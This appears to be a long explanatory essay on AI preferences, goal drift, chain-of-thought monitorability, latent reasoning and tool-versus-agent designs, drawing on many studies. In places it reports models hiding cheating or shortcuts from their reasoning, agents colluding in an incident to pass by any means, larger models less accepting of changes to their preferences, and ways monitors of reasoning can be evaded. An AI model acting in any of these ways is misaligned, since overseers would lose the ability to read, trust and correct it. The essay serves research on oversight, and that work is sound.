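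P(model prefers *x* to *y*) = Φ[(*μ<sub>x</sub>* − *μ<sub>y</sub>*) ÷ √(*σ<sub>x</sub>*<sup>2</sup> + *σ<sub>y</sub>*<sup>2</sup>)],

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability. If *x* has an average utility 1 higher than *y* and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

Larger models made choices that better fitted a set of utilities. A model that chose at random would prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in a quarter of all groups of three events. The largest models had such cycles less than 1% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

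Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were also less inclined to accept future changes to their preferences, although Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that the models would resist them. But larger models were generally more averse to gaining power by coercion.

The preferences of different models became more alike as the models grew, probably because developers train them on much of the same text. Mazeika and colleagues also trained one model further to match its preferences to those of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced its political bias, and the effect carried over to new scenarios. Both results suggest that models get their preferences from training.

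Critics doubt that fitting utilities to a fixed list of answers reveals much about values. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the descriptions and wrote seven versions of each, varying the degree of a desirable or undesirable feature. A model that prefers a cure for a mild disease to some other event should prefer a cure for a serious disease to that event at least as often. The models chose between every version and each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

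| Model | Comparisons passed without reasoning | Comparisons passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Giving a model time to reason helped more than making it larger, and the full-sized GPT-5.4 did worse than Mini both with and without reasoning. This counts against the idea that consistent values emerge just from making models larger.

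But the test is deliberately strict. Each comparison has six steps from one version to the next, and even a small dip at any step fails the whole comparison. A model that handled each step correctly 91.5% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 59% of comparisons. So a score like GPT-5.4's could come from preferences that mostly change in the right direction but are somewhat noisy.

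The form of a question also affects models' answers. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models what a particular person would pay for various items. The difference between the prices of two items should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them. No single set of utilities could reproduce the models' answers to these questions. Because the models were estimating somebody else's preferences, the results are weaker evidence about whether models have stable preferences of their own.

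Even a consistent preference may have little effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and used them to predict further choices with 94% accuracy. They then entered the models in imaginary competitions to write essays, grant proposals and other texts. If the model's work won, a sponsor would fund a cause that the model had ranked highly in one trial of each pair, and one it had ranked low in the other. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the favoured cause 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When Zhou and Ackerman instead told the models how important it was to do well, the resulting work won 76.8% of the time.

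The models were like a person who has firm opinions about which charity deserves money but works no harder to raise money for it. Some values did affect their work, though. When winning would fund something harmful, the models' texts won only 40.5% of the time against texts written with no sponsor. This looks more like an aversion from safety training than a goal of their own, but it carried over from training into a writing task without any instruction to do worse.

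### Whether agents keep the goals they receive

An agent that receives a goal may lose it before a long task is over, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it with a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model, gave the agent a goal such as minimising emissions. News articles and emails from stakeholders then argued for a competing goal, such as profit, without ever instructing the agent to change. The main drift score is

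share of the budget invested according to the goal without pressure − share invested that way under pressure.

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

All four models tested drifted. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents meant to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those meant to minimise emissions. Telling an agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably.

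Agents had more difficulty when they had to pursue a temporary goal first and then return to the original one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed this almost perfectly even after 64 simulated quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Agents were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its own replies with meaningless strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. Agents apparently tend to copy whatever they have been doing, though Arike and colleagues consider this evidence only suggestive. They studied only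 goals given in prompts, so their results do not show whether goals learned in training would drift the same way.

Newer models stick to their goals better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test for 30 quarters, and every model except GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift. They then had other models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning, which had been steady on their own, continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. A pattern of behaviour can therefore pass from one network to another through text alone, as the plan in the portfolio example would.

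In another of their tests, an agent pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to switch. The old goal persisted after the instruction that created it was gone, presumably because the record of the agent's past actions still showed it pursuing profit. With reasoning turned on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched.

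Agents may also drift from their goals in a consistent direction. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents broke some kinds of instruction much more readily than others. It identifies a model's values, outside pressure and accumulated context as three major factors in drift, and cites earlier results in which agents were more likely to abandon a goal that conflicted with their values. An agent that drifts from its assigned goal may therefore be moving towards preferences from its training, which last longer than any prompt.

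Menon and colleagues point out that drift currently provides some protection, because an agent that can't hold a goal for long can't carry out a long deception. But developers have good commercial reasons to eliminate drift, since customers want agents that stay on task. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agent systems already break goals into smaller ones and check whether they have met them before declaring a task finished. Drift can still go unnoticed because it builds up from steps that each look reasonable, so the paper uses RL to train a second agent to detect and correct it during the task. An agent that drifts less would also be more likely to keep pursuing a harmful goal if it had acquired one.

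## The claim that language models reason in readable text

An agent that kept a harmful goal might still reveal it in writing. Today's leading models work through hard problems in ordinary language before they answer, which reassures many people because anyone who reads the text could notice a harmful plan. Someone who relies on this can accept that models have goals, foresight and memory, as long as people can see how the models use them.

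### Why models write out their reasoning

A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use the results of lower layers, both for the current token and, through attention, for earlier tokens, but not the results of higher layers. This limits the network's *serial depth*, the number of steps it can take in sequence when each depends on the last. A network with 100 layers can complete a chain of at most 100 layer steps before it produces a token, however long the prompt is.

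A model gets around the limit by writing. Software feeds each new token back in at the bottom of the stack, so a result from the top layer becomes available to every layer again. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) compare the text to working memory and point out that it is the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones.

The table gives the maximum number of serial steps for a network with 100 layers, depending on how many tokens it writes and how many times it runs its layers for each token.

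| Design | No written reasoning | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers run once | 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Layers run twice | 200 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Layers run ten times | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

Running the layers twice raises the number of steps the network can take without writing text from 100 to 200, which is still only 1/500 of the number the ordinary network can take with 1,000 tokens. But it also halves the minimum text needed for a given number of steps. Reasoning that takes 10,000 steps needs at least 100 tokens in the ordinary network and 50 in the looped one.

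Real reasoning stays far below these limits because many tokens only supply grammar or repeat earlier text. Some hard tasks also need few serial steps. A network can check every word on a page for spelling mistakes at the same time, but it has to work through six deaths and two remarriages one after another to determine who inherits a house.

Early language models wrote out their reasoning only when a user asked them to reason step by step. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) dates the change at his company to RLSlow, a mid-2023 research project. The project's first results convinced him that reinforcement learning could teach pretrained models to form their own chains of thought.

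The architecture explains why models produce text but not why people can read it, since a network could in principle give its tokens private meanings. Korbak and colleagues attribute the ordinary English to pretraining, which gives models a strong tendency to use words as people do. They also warn that much more RL on results could weaken this tendency, since a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not a person could follow the reasoning.

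### Reasoning that has to be written

Korbak and colleagues, a group of about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, distinguish between a model's *necessity* to think out loud, when it can't do the task any other way, and its *propensity* to do so, when it could manage without. For example, a person needs paper to multiply two six-digit numbers, but may write a shopping list for milk and bread even though they could remember both items.

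Necessity matters much more for safety than propensity, because any change in training can remove a propensity, while a necessity lasts until the model can do the task without writing out its reasoning. So it matters whether dangerous acts require long reasoning. Breaking into a well-defended network over several weeks surely does, but writing a misleading sentence in an email may not. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe risks would require it, especially those that involve planning, but they call the question open. They add that fewer harmful acts will need reasoning as people entrust AI with more important work. For example, an AI that already runs a power station could cause a blackout with one command.

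Even when a model has to write out some of its reasoning, the steps that would alarm a reader may not be among those it writes. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer chains of thought usually reveal more about what a model is doing, and that leading models could generally, though not perfectly, be monitored this way.

### Readable text can be unfaithful

Text is readable if a person can understand it, and *faithful* if it gives the real reasons for the answer. If a clerk rejects an applicant out of prejudice but writes "insufficient references", the explanation is readable but not faithful.

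In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a language model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models began to choose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints in questions for reasoning models and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

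Both experiments used questions that a model can answer with little or no writing, so they tested whether a model tends to state its actual reasons when it doesn't need to write them out. A model that needs its text to reach an answer can't easily fill it with irrelevant reasons. But the results show that a chain of thought can't be treated as a full transcript of a model's reasoning. Attention also carries a great deal of unwritten information from token to token.

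Faithfulness also depends on how developers train the model. A model has little to gain from making its reasoning look good if only its answer is rewarded, but it may learn to write what earns approval when developers also reward or penalise the reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a Google safety card describing a small experimental run of this kind, in which the model took more illegitimate shortcuts as training went on but wrote about them less. Most developers say they try to avoid such training, but it can happen by mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in around 8% of episodes, at least the second such accident.

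### Agents that keep their goals in words

The most ambitious argument from readability goes beyond chains of thought. In their 2023 paper on language agents, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini discuss systems such as the characters in a simulated town that researchers at Stanford University built that year. Each character had a file of observations, plans and aims in English. Software repeatedly prompted a language model with parts of the file to generate the character's next action, then recorded the result. When the researchers gave one character the wish to hold a Valentine's Day party, she invited others, who passed on the news and turned up.

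Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that agents of this kind ease three problems that make AI hard to control:

- It is difficult to write a reward function that captures what people want, but a language agent can take its goal from a sentence, which the model interprets with ordinary common sense.
- An agent trained by RL may learn a different goal from the one its designers had in mind. A language agent doesn't have to learn its goal from rewards at all.
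- Nobody can read a goal directly from a network's weights, but anyone can open a language agent's files.

"Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe" concludes that the rise of these agents significantly lowers that risk, because the agents act on stated beliefs and desires and people can predict them much as they predict one another.

This argument works only if the files determine what the agent does, which requires a language model that adds no aims of its own. That was a reasonable assumption about the models of early 2023. Since then, developers have trained the models inside their agents with large amounts of RL on results, which brings the first two problems back inside the network. Goldstein and Peter Salib acknowledge this risk in a later article. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents appeared to be trying to get a pass by any means, an aim that was not in any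 written instruction.

The third benefit has held up better. The agents wrote to one another in readable language, and Wijk and colleagues could use these messages and other records to work out who had organised what. But this readability is a feature of the software around the model, and developers could replace the files with stored lists of internal numbers. They have some commercial reasons not to, since engineers can debug an English file and a company that changes its AI supplier can give the same file to the new model. These are stronger reasons to keep notes in words between sessions than to reason in words within a session.

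### Latent reasoning and recurrent depth

A token carries much less information than the internal state that produced it. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 200,000 conveys at most about 18 bits, while the internal state might consist of 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 160,000 bits. Even if most of those bits are redundant, the token leaves out a lot of information.

*Latent reasoning*, which people also call neuralese, avoids this loss by keeping the reasoning in internal numbers. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced a method called Coconut, which works as follows:

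1. The model reads a question in the normal way.
2. Instead of choosing a token, software takes the numbers from the top layer and feeds them straight back in at the bottom. Hao and colleagues call this a continuous thought.
3. After a set number of continuous thoughts, the model switches back to words and writes its answer.

Hao and colleagues taught GPT-2 to reason in continuous thoughts by starting with examples of written reasoning and replacing more of the written steps at each stage. The model got 34% of school mathematics problems right this way, compared with 43% when it reasoned in words and 17% when it answered immediately. On logic puzzles that required searching many possible connections, it got 97% right, compared with 78% in words, and used fewer than a third as many steps. The researchers found signs that one continuous thought could hold several possible next moves at once,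 while a written sentence usually gives only one.

A model with *recurrent depth* still writes tokens but does more computation before each one. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) describes a model with 3.5 billion parameters that has two layers to take in the text, four in the middle that can run any number of times, and two to produce the output. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight. With one loop, the model solved almost no school mathematics problems, and its scores rose as the loops increased. Scores on easy questions stopped rising after a few loops, while scores on harder ones kept rising for longer.

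These two designs threaten readability to very different degrees. In Coconut, information passes from the top of the network back to the bottom without being written as text, so 1,000 continuous thoughts in a 100-layer network would allow 100,000 serial steps that nobody could read. A looped transformer still has to write a token to pass a result back to the bottom once its loops are finished, so the number of loops limits how many steps it can take between tokens. With two loops, most of a long chain of reasoning is still written out, but with a thousand loops the difference from Coconut would hardly matter.

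Latent reasoning is also harder to train in parallel. In ordinary pretraining, the whole text is known in advance, so a developer can train on all its positions at once. But each continuous thought depends on the one before, so the computer must work through them in order. This helps explain why the idea interested researchers for years before there was any sign of it in a leading commercial model.

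### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. The report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". A news brief by Chivers (2026) was headlined *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts*.

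Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that the model used recurrence. If he is right, Astra belongs at most in the second row of the table above and has to write down much of any long argument. Calling it a neuralese model would then be misleading, since every transformer does some unwritten computation and Astra does at most twice as many steps of it per token as GPT-4, a model from 2023.

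However, this figure doesn't show how Astra's depth compares with that of its immediate predecessor. GPT-4 was a large model for its time, and OpenAI has never published its number of layers. If the models between GPT-4 and Astra were shallower, Astra could be a bigger increase in depth over its predecessor than over GPT-4. For example, if GPT-4 had 120 layers and the predecessor had 60, a 240-layer model would be within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth but four times as deep as the predecessor.

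Doubling a model's depth can also more than double what it can do without writing. Suppose a test consists of problems that need between 120 and 180 serial steps. Without writing, a network limited to 100 steps would fail nearly all of them, while one limited to 200 might solve nearly all. We would need experiments to learn whether Astra crossed many thresholds like this, since we can't infer it from a ratio of depths.

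Some critics objected to the precedent more than to the model. Hashim reports that they wanted a norm against ever giving up readability for better performance, so they thought no company should take any step that might weaken it. Recurrent depth gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model, so companies have an incentive to use it even if it weakens readability. The technique does not limit developers to two loops, and the number is low at present because OpenAI decided to keep it low.

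OpenAI's tests of Astra gave the critics some support. In the system card, the safety document it published with the model, OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning text reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning text revealed about theirs. OpenAI attributes this to Astra's greater intelligence, not to its architecture.

### Better prediction and unwritten reasoning

OpenAI's explanation depends on a link between how well a model predicts text and how much it can do without writing out its reasoning. The usual measure of prediction is perplexity. Its natural logarithm, the log-perplexity, is the pretraining loss averaged over all tokens (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

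Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 50% in one place and 12.5% in another. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69 and 2.08, and their average is 1.39. Perplexity is *e* raised to that power, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki published this figure for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, using a sample of the company's code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. This means the typical probability that a model gives to the correct token grew by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year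 in the second.

Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study of what makes chains of thought less informative. The study measured this indirectly, by how well a model performs when it has to answer without written reasoning and by its *controllability*, which is how well the model can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning text. Reasoning text is better evidence of what produced an answer if the model can't shape that text at will.

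Wang and colleagues found that lower perplexity and some architectural changes improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. They call both measures imperfect but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

Controllability has increased quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, and none followed such instructions more than 15.4% of the time. Some wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to comply, but continued to fail. By September, OpenAI reported 60.9% in its system card for Astra, for chains of thought of around 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

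The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity, meaning those that predict text better, can do more without writing out their reasoning. It argues that better prediction reliably increases this ability and that looped designs can add to it.

The link may exist because a network that is pretrained to predict better can recall more results that it would otherwise have to calculate, much as an adult remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 while a child adds eights. The number of layers limits how many steps the network can take for each token, but not how much it achieves in each step. If a problem has twelve intermediate results and a model can compute two per token, it has to write at least six tokens. A better model of the same depth that computes four per token needs only three.

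This may also explain why readable reasoning looked so dependable in 2025. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Most of the progress in that period came from training after pretraining, which taught models to write longer chains of thought. Researchers therefore came to rely on the text while models were learning to use more of it and were hardly improving at reasoning without it. According to the post, the new gains in pretraining began with GPT-5.3.

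The perplexity data have weaknesses. According to the same blog, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period, which may affect comparisons, and the sample of code was small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though the blog's author doubts it. But the evidence about readability doesn't come only from OpenAI. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on leading models before their release. Many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

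### Whether architecture or scale is to blame

If architecture caused most of the loss of readability, developers could prevent more of it by agreeing not to loop their models' layers. If better prediction causes most of it, readability would also decline in ordinary transformers, so such an agreement would only slow the loss.

One reason to attribute the trend to better prediction is that the trend appears in many models, including some built before anyone reported recurrent depth in a commercial system. OpenAI's study also found effects of both perplexity and architecture. And if Pachocki's figure is accurate, Astra's depth changed only modestly.

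Critics of OpenAI argue that Astra's reasoning became harder to read than the earlier trend would predict, so something besides general capability must have changed. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra was by far the best of OpenAI's models at mathematics without written reasoning, but warned that some of the test problems may have been in the training data. Recurrent depth is an obvious possible cause, because it is designed to let a network do more computation before it writes.

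Outsiders can't separate these causes, because Astra differed from its predecessors in several ways at once. The two explanations also overlap, because looping a network's layers may itself improve its predictions. If it does, someone reading a graph of unwritten reasoning against perplexity would attribute some of the architecture's effect to better prediction. The most useful evidence would come from comparing two models with the same training data and perplexity, only one of which is looped. OpenAI could train such a pair, at least on a small scale.

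On present evidence, better prediction probably accounts for most of the gradual decline. Recurrent depth probably accounts for part of the sudden drop with Astra, but how much is uncertain. The rise in controllability seems to come largely from RL and from training on the output of other models, rather than from the number of layers.

Two loops make a small difference, but a design like Coconut could remove the need for text altogether in a single generation of models, which no plausible gain in prediction would do. So architecture may be the greater threat to readable reasoning, even if it has contributed little so far. A change of method has made AI less transparent before, when neural networks replaced programs whose rules people could read.

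### Training models to write more informative reasoning

If training can make reasoning text less informative, it may also be able to make it more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extra stage of training that rewards a model according to how much its chain of thought reveals about the output that follows.

For each prompt, the model makes several attempts, each with its own chain of thought and output. The reward for an attempt is

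The measure compares the probability of a model's output given its own chain of thought with the average probability of that output over all the chains of thought. It subtracts the log of the second probability from the log of the first and divides the result by the length of the output.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question, and one of them ends in the one-token answer "17". That answer has a probability of 80% after its own chain of thought and 20%, 10% and 10% after the other three, so the average is 30%. The reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98. If "17" had been equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero, because its own chain of thought would have made the answer no more likely than the others did.

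A model could try to earn this reward by inventing a private code in which, for example, "however" means the answer is 17. Anwar and colleagues discourage this by penalising changes to the outputs that follow a given chain of thought. They also focus the training on the least informative attempts, because a good average could hide the cases that matter most. No person or program judges the reasoning during this training, so the model gets no reward for pleasing a particular reader.

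In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reason more briefly, as companies do to save money. Another model rated how complete and how understandable its reasoning was. On a set of difficult science questions, the combined score fell from 3.79 out of 4 to 3.48. Extra training then recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the saving in tokens. On competition mathematics, which the model hadn't practised in this stage, the training recovered only 24% of the loss.

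A harder case was a small model whose earlier training had taught it to leave its cheating on programming tests out of its reasoning. At first, a program that read only the reasoning detected 1.4% of the cheating. After the new training, the program detected 37.4%, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer reasoning raised the detection rate to only 3.9%, so the improvement came from what the text contained. The program still missed more than 60% of the cheating.

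The method also has a theoretical gap, which *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) sets out for the same reward. The information that reasoning gives about an output is the sum of two parts:

information about the output = information about the trait people care about + information about everything else in the output.

Training makes a chain of thought more informative about the answer overall, but the added information could concern the answer's wording and not its honesty, such as whether the model cheated. In the paper's results, overall informativeness and informativeness about honesty generally improved together.

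Results like these make it harder to treat the decline in readability as inevitable. Readability depends partly on what developers reward, and they could reward it more. This kind of training can make a model more inclined to write informatively, but it can't make writing necessary again, because a model that can solve a problem without writing out the steps will still be able to do so afterwards. As unwritten reasoning improves, people who rely on the text will depend less on a limit of the transformer and more on developers continuing to train models to show their reasoning, even when a model that wrote less would be cheaper to run.

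## Keeping AI systems from becoming agents by choice

The reassurances so far rest on facts about language models, such as the text they learn from or the structure of the network. Another reassurance is that people don't have to build agents, whatever technology they use. They could build systems that only give advice, or divide the work among many limited programs. Someone who expects language models to disappear can still accept this argument.

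### Tool AI

In 2012, Karnofsky criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about superintelligent agents, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his main example, Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can. It scores possible routes and shows the best one, and a user who dislikes it can ask for another. The program has no reason to trick users into taking a particular road.

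Karnofsky reduced the difference between a tool and an agent to two short sets of instructions, which *Tools versus agents* quotes. Both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool describes it to a person, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. If someone asked for a way to prevent human suffering, the calculation might produce two plans, curing all diseases and killing everyone. An agent would carry out whichever scored higher, but a tool would list both, and its user would reject the second.

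According to *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction?*, Karnofsky thought this should be "our default picture of how AGI [artificial general intelligence] will work".

An AI tool stays a tool only as long as a person checks its plans and nobody instructs it to carry them out. People check less as they come to trust a system, and a summary can leave out a plan's worst side effect. Adding the instruction is also easy, and the tool may recommend it. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the tool is one of its owner's most useful resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. For example, a shopkeeper who asks for the cheapest way to manage stock may be told to connect the software to the ordering system and leave it running. The shopkeeper then has enough reason to do so, even if the software has no goals of its own.

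### Many services in place of one agent

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services. Each service does one kind of task within a fixed budget and time limit. To plan a hospital, for instance, one system might draft designs, another estimate costs and a third look for fire hazards, while people choose among the results. The work of improving AI can be divided in the same way. Drexler argued that services could together do whatever a superintelligent agent could do, including developing new services, without any of them having a broad long-term goal.

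Services might still work together against their users. Drexler thought developers could prevent this by giving the services different training and information and having them check one another. He didn't claim that agents were impossible or harmless. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of concerns about agents "is assumed, not debated".

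The Hugging Face incident shows how much this proposal depends on keeping the services apart. Each agent had a bounded exercise to do alone, but many began working together once they could exchange messages. Because the agents all came from one developer, they lacked the variety that Drexler recommends, so the incident only partly tests his idea.

Developers can also deliberately build an agent out of bounded services. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026), from the UK research funding agency ARIA, describes a system called Albert. One part of Albert explores a laboratory environment, a second proposes hypotheses and experiments, and a third chooses which hypothesis to test next. Each part has a narrow job, but the whole system keeps choosing and running experiments until it judges that it has found all the laws it was looking for. Albert as a whole would count as goal-directed under most of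 the definitions discussed earlier.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI that estimates probabilities and pursues no goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero a few months later to build it. Bengio and his co-authors think current training produces goals nobody intended, because models first imitate people, who have goals, and then learn to say whatever earns approval.

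Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design in three stages:

1. Software rewrites the training data so that most text becomes a record of who said what. "The bridge is safe" becomes "the contractor wrote that the bridge is safe". Only things like direct measurements and proofs count as facts.
2. A network, the predictor, learns to estimate how likely a statement is to be true given the evidence. To explain the contractor's sentence, it must consider whether the bridge really is safe, as well as other explanations, such as that the contractor wants to be paid.
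3. A separate program, the guardrail, asks the predictor how much releasing an answer would raise the chance of some harm that the designers have specified. If the increase is too large, it withholds the answer.

The guardrail measures how much an answer raises the log-odds of harm, which is the logarithm of the chance that the harm happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose the limit is 0.5. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2% adds about 0.70, so the guardrail withholds it. An answer that raises the chance from 1% to 1.2% adds about 0.18, so the guardrail allows it. Ten such answers could raise the chance to about 6% if their effects on the log-odds added up, so Bengio and colleagues note that limiting single answers is not enough to make a whole deployment safe.

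A training rule is meant to keep the predictor from becoming an agent. Nothing in training may depend on what a prediction causes after its release. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can make it fail by frightening customers into withdrawing their money. A system rewarded whenever its forecasts came true could learn to make such forecasts. Scientist AI learns from a fixed set of past data, so it would get no reward for causing a bank run. The 2025 proposal also includes the safeguard of asking what would happen in a world where the system didn't exist.

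Scientist AI's training resembles short-sighted training but is stricter, because it gives no reward for any result. MONA, a short-sighted method, still rewards an action for its immediate result.

### The safety proof and its assumptions

Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are sorted into groups with similar overall error. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

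They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, Scientist AI guards a mental-health chatbot, and a disaster requires it to approve 100 harmful messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

Bengio and colleagues offer the figure only as an illustration, and it depends almost entirely on assuming independence. A network that wrongly treated flattery as harmless might approve all 10,000 messages. If 1% of predictors made that mistake, the share would be 1%. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but neither *C* nor *R* can be calculated directly, and the proof is a few lines of algebra once one assumes that *C* is limited. Researchers could show that *R* is too large by finding many dangerous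 predictors with similar overall error, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that *R* is small.

The proof also covers only goals that arise inside the predictor, so it doesn't apply when a person asks the predictor which action would most likely double a company's profits and writes a short program to carry out the answer. That program turns Scientist AI into an agent, just as one extra instruction turns Karnofsky's tool into one.

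### What LawZero has built by late 2026

LawZero has a theory and substantial funding, but it hasn't yet shown a working product. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the July paper as a formal argument that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. The same month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components. In September, LawZero announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

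LawZero intends its first product to be a guardrail that blocks actions by other companies' agents when it judges them too risky. Companies could use the guardrail without giving up agents, but the predictor would have to understand what a leading agent is doing, and nobody has shown that a system trained under LawZero's rules can do that.

### Whether users want agents

In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, argued that tools would lose to agents for two reasons. The first is that customers would prefer agents. A driver wants to get to the destination, and directions are a poor substitute for a car that drives there by itself.

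People also slow a process down. Suppose a program takes 30 minutes to write some code and an engineer takes 30 minutes to check it. If the program becomes ten times faster, the whole job still takes 33 minutes, compared with three without the check. The faster the AI gets, the larger the share of time its owner saves by removing the person. The person may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, human players at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

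When *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction?* appeared in 2023, the best-known AI product was a chatbot that answered questions, which seemed to support Karnofsky's view. The products companies have sold since then favour Gwern's. In 2025 OpenAI released agents that could operate a web browser and write software. Anthropic made its coding agent, Claude Code, generally available that May, and said that by November the product was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that laboratories make AI agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it.

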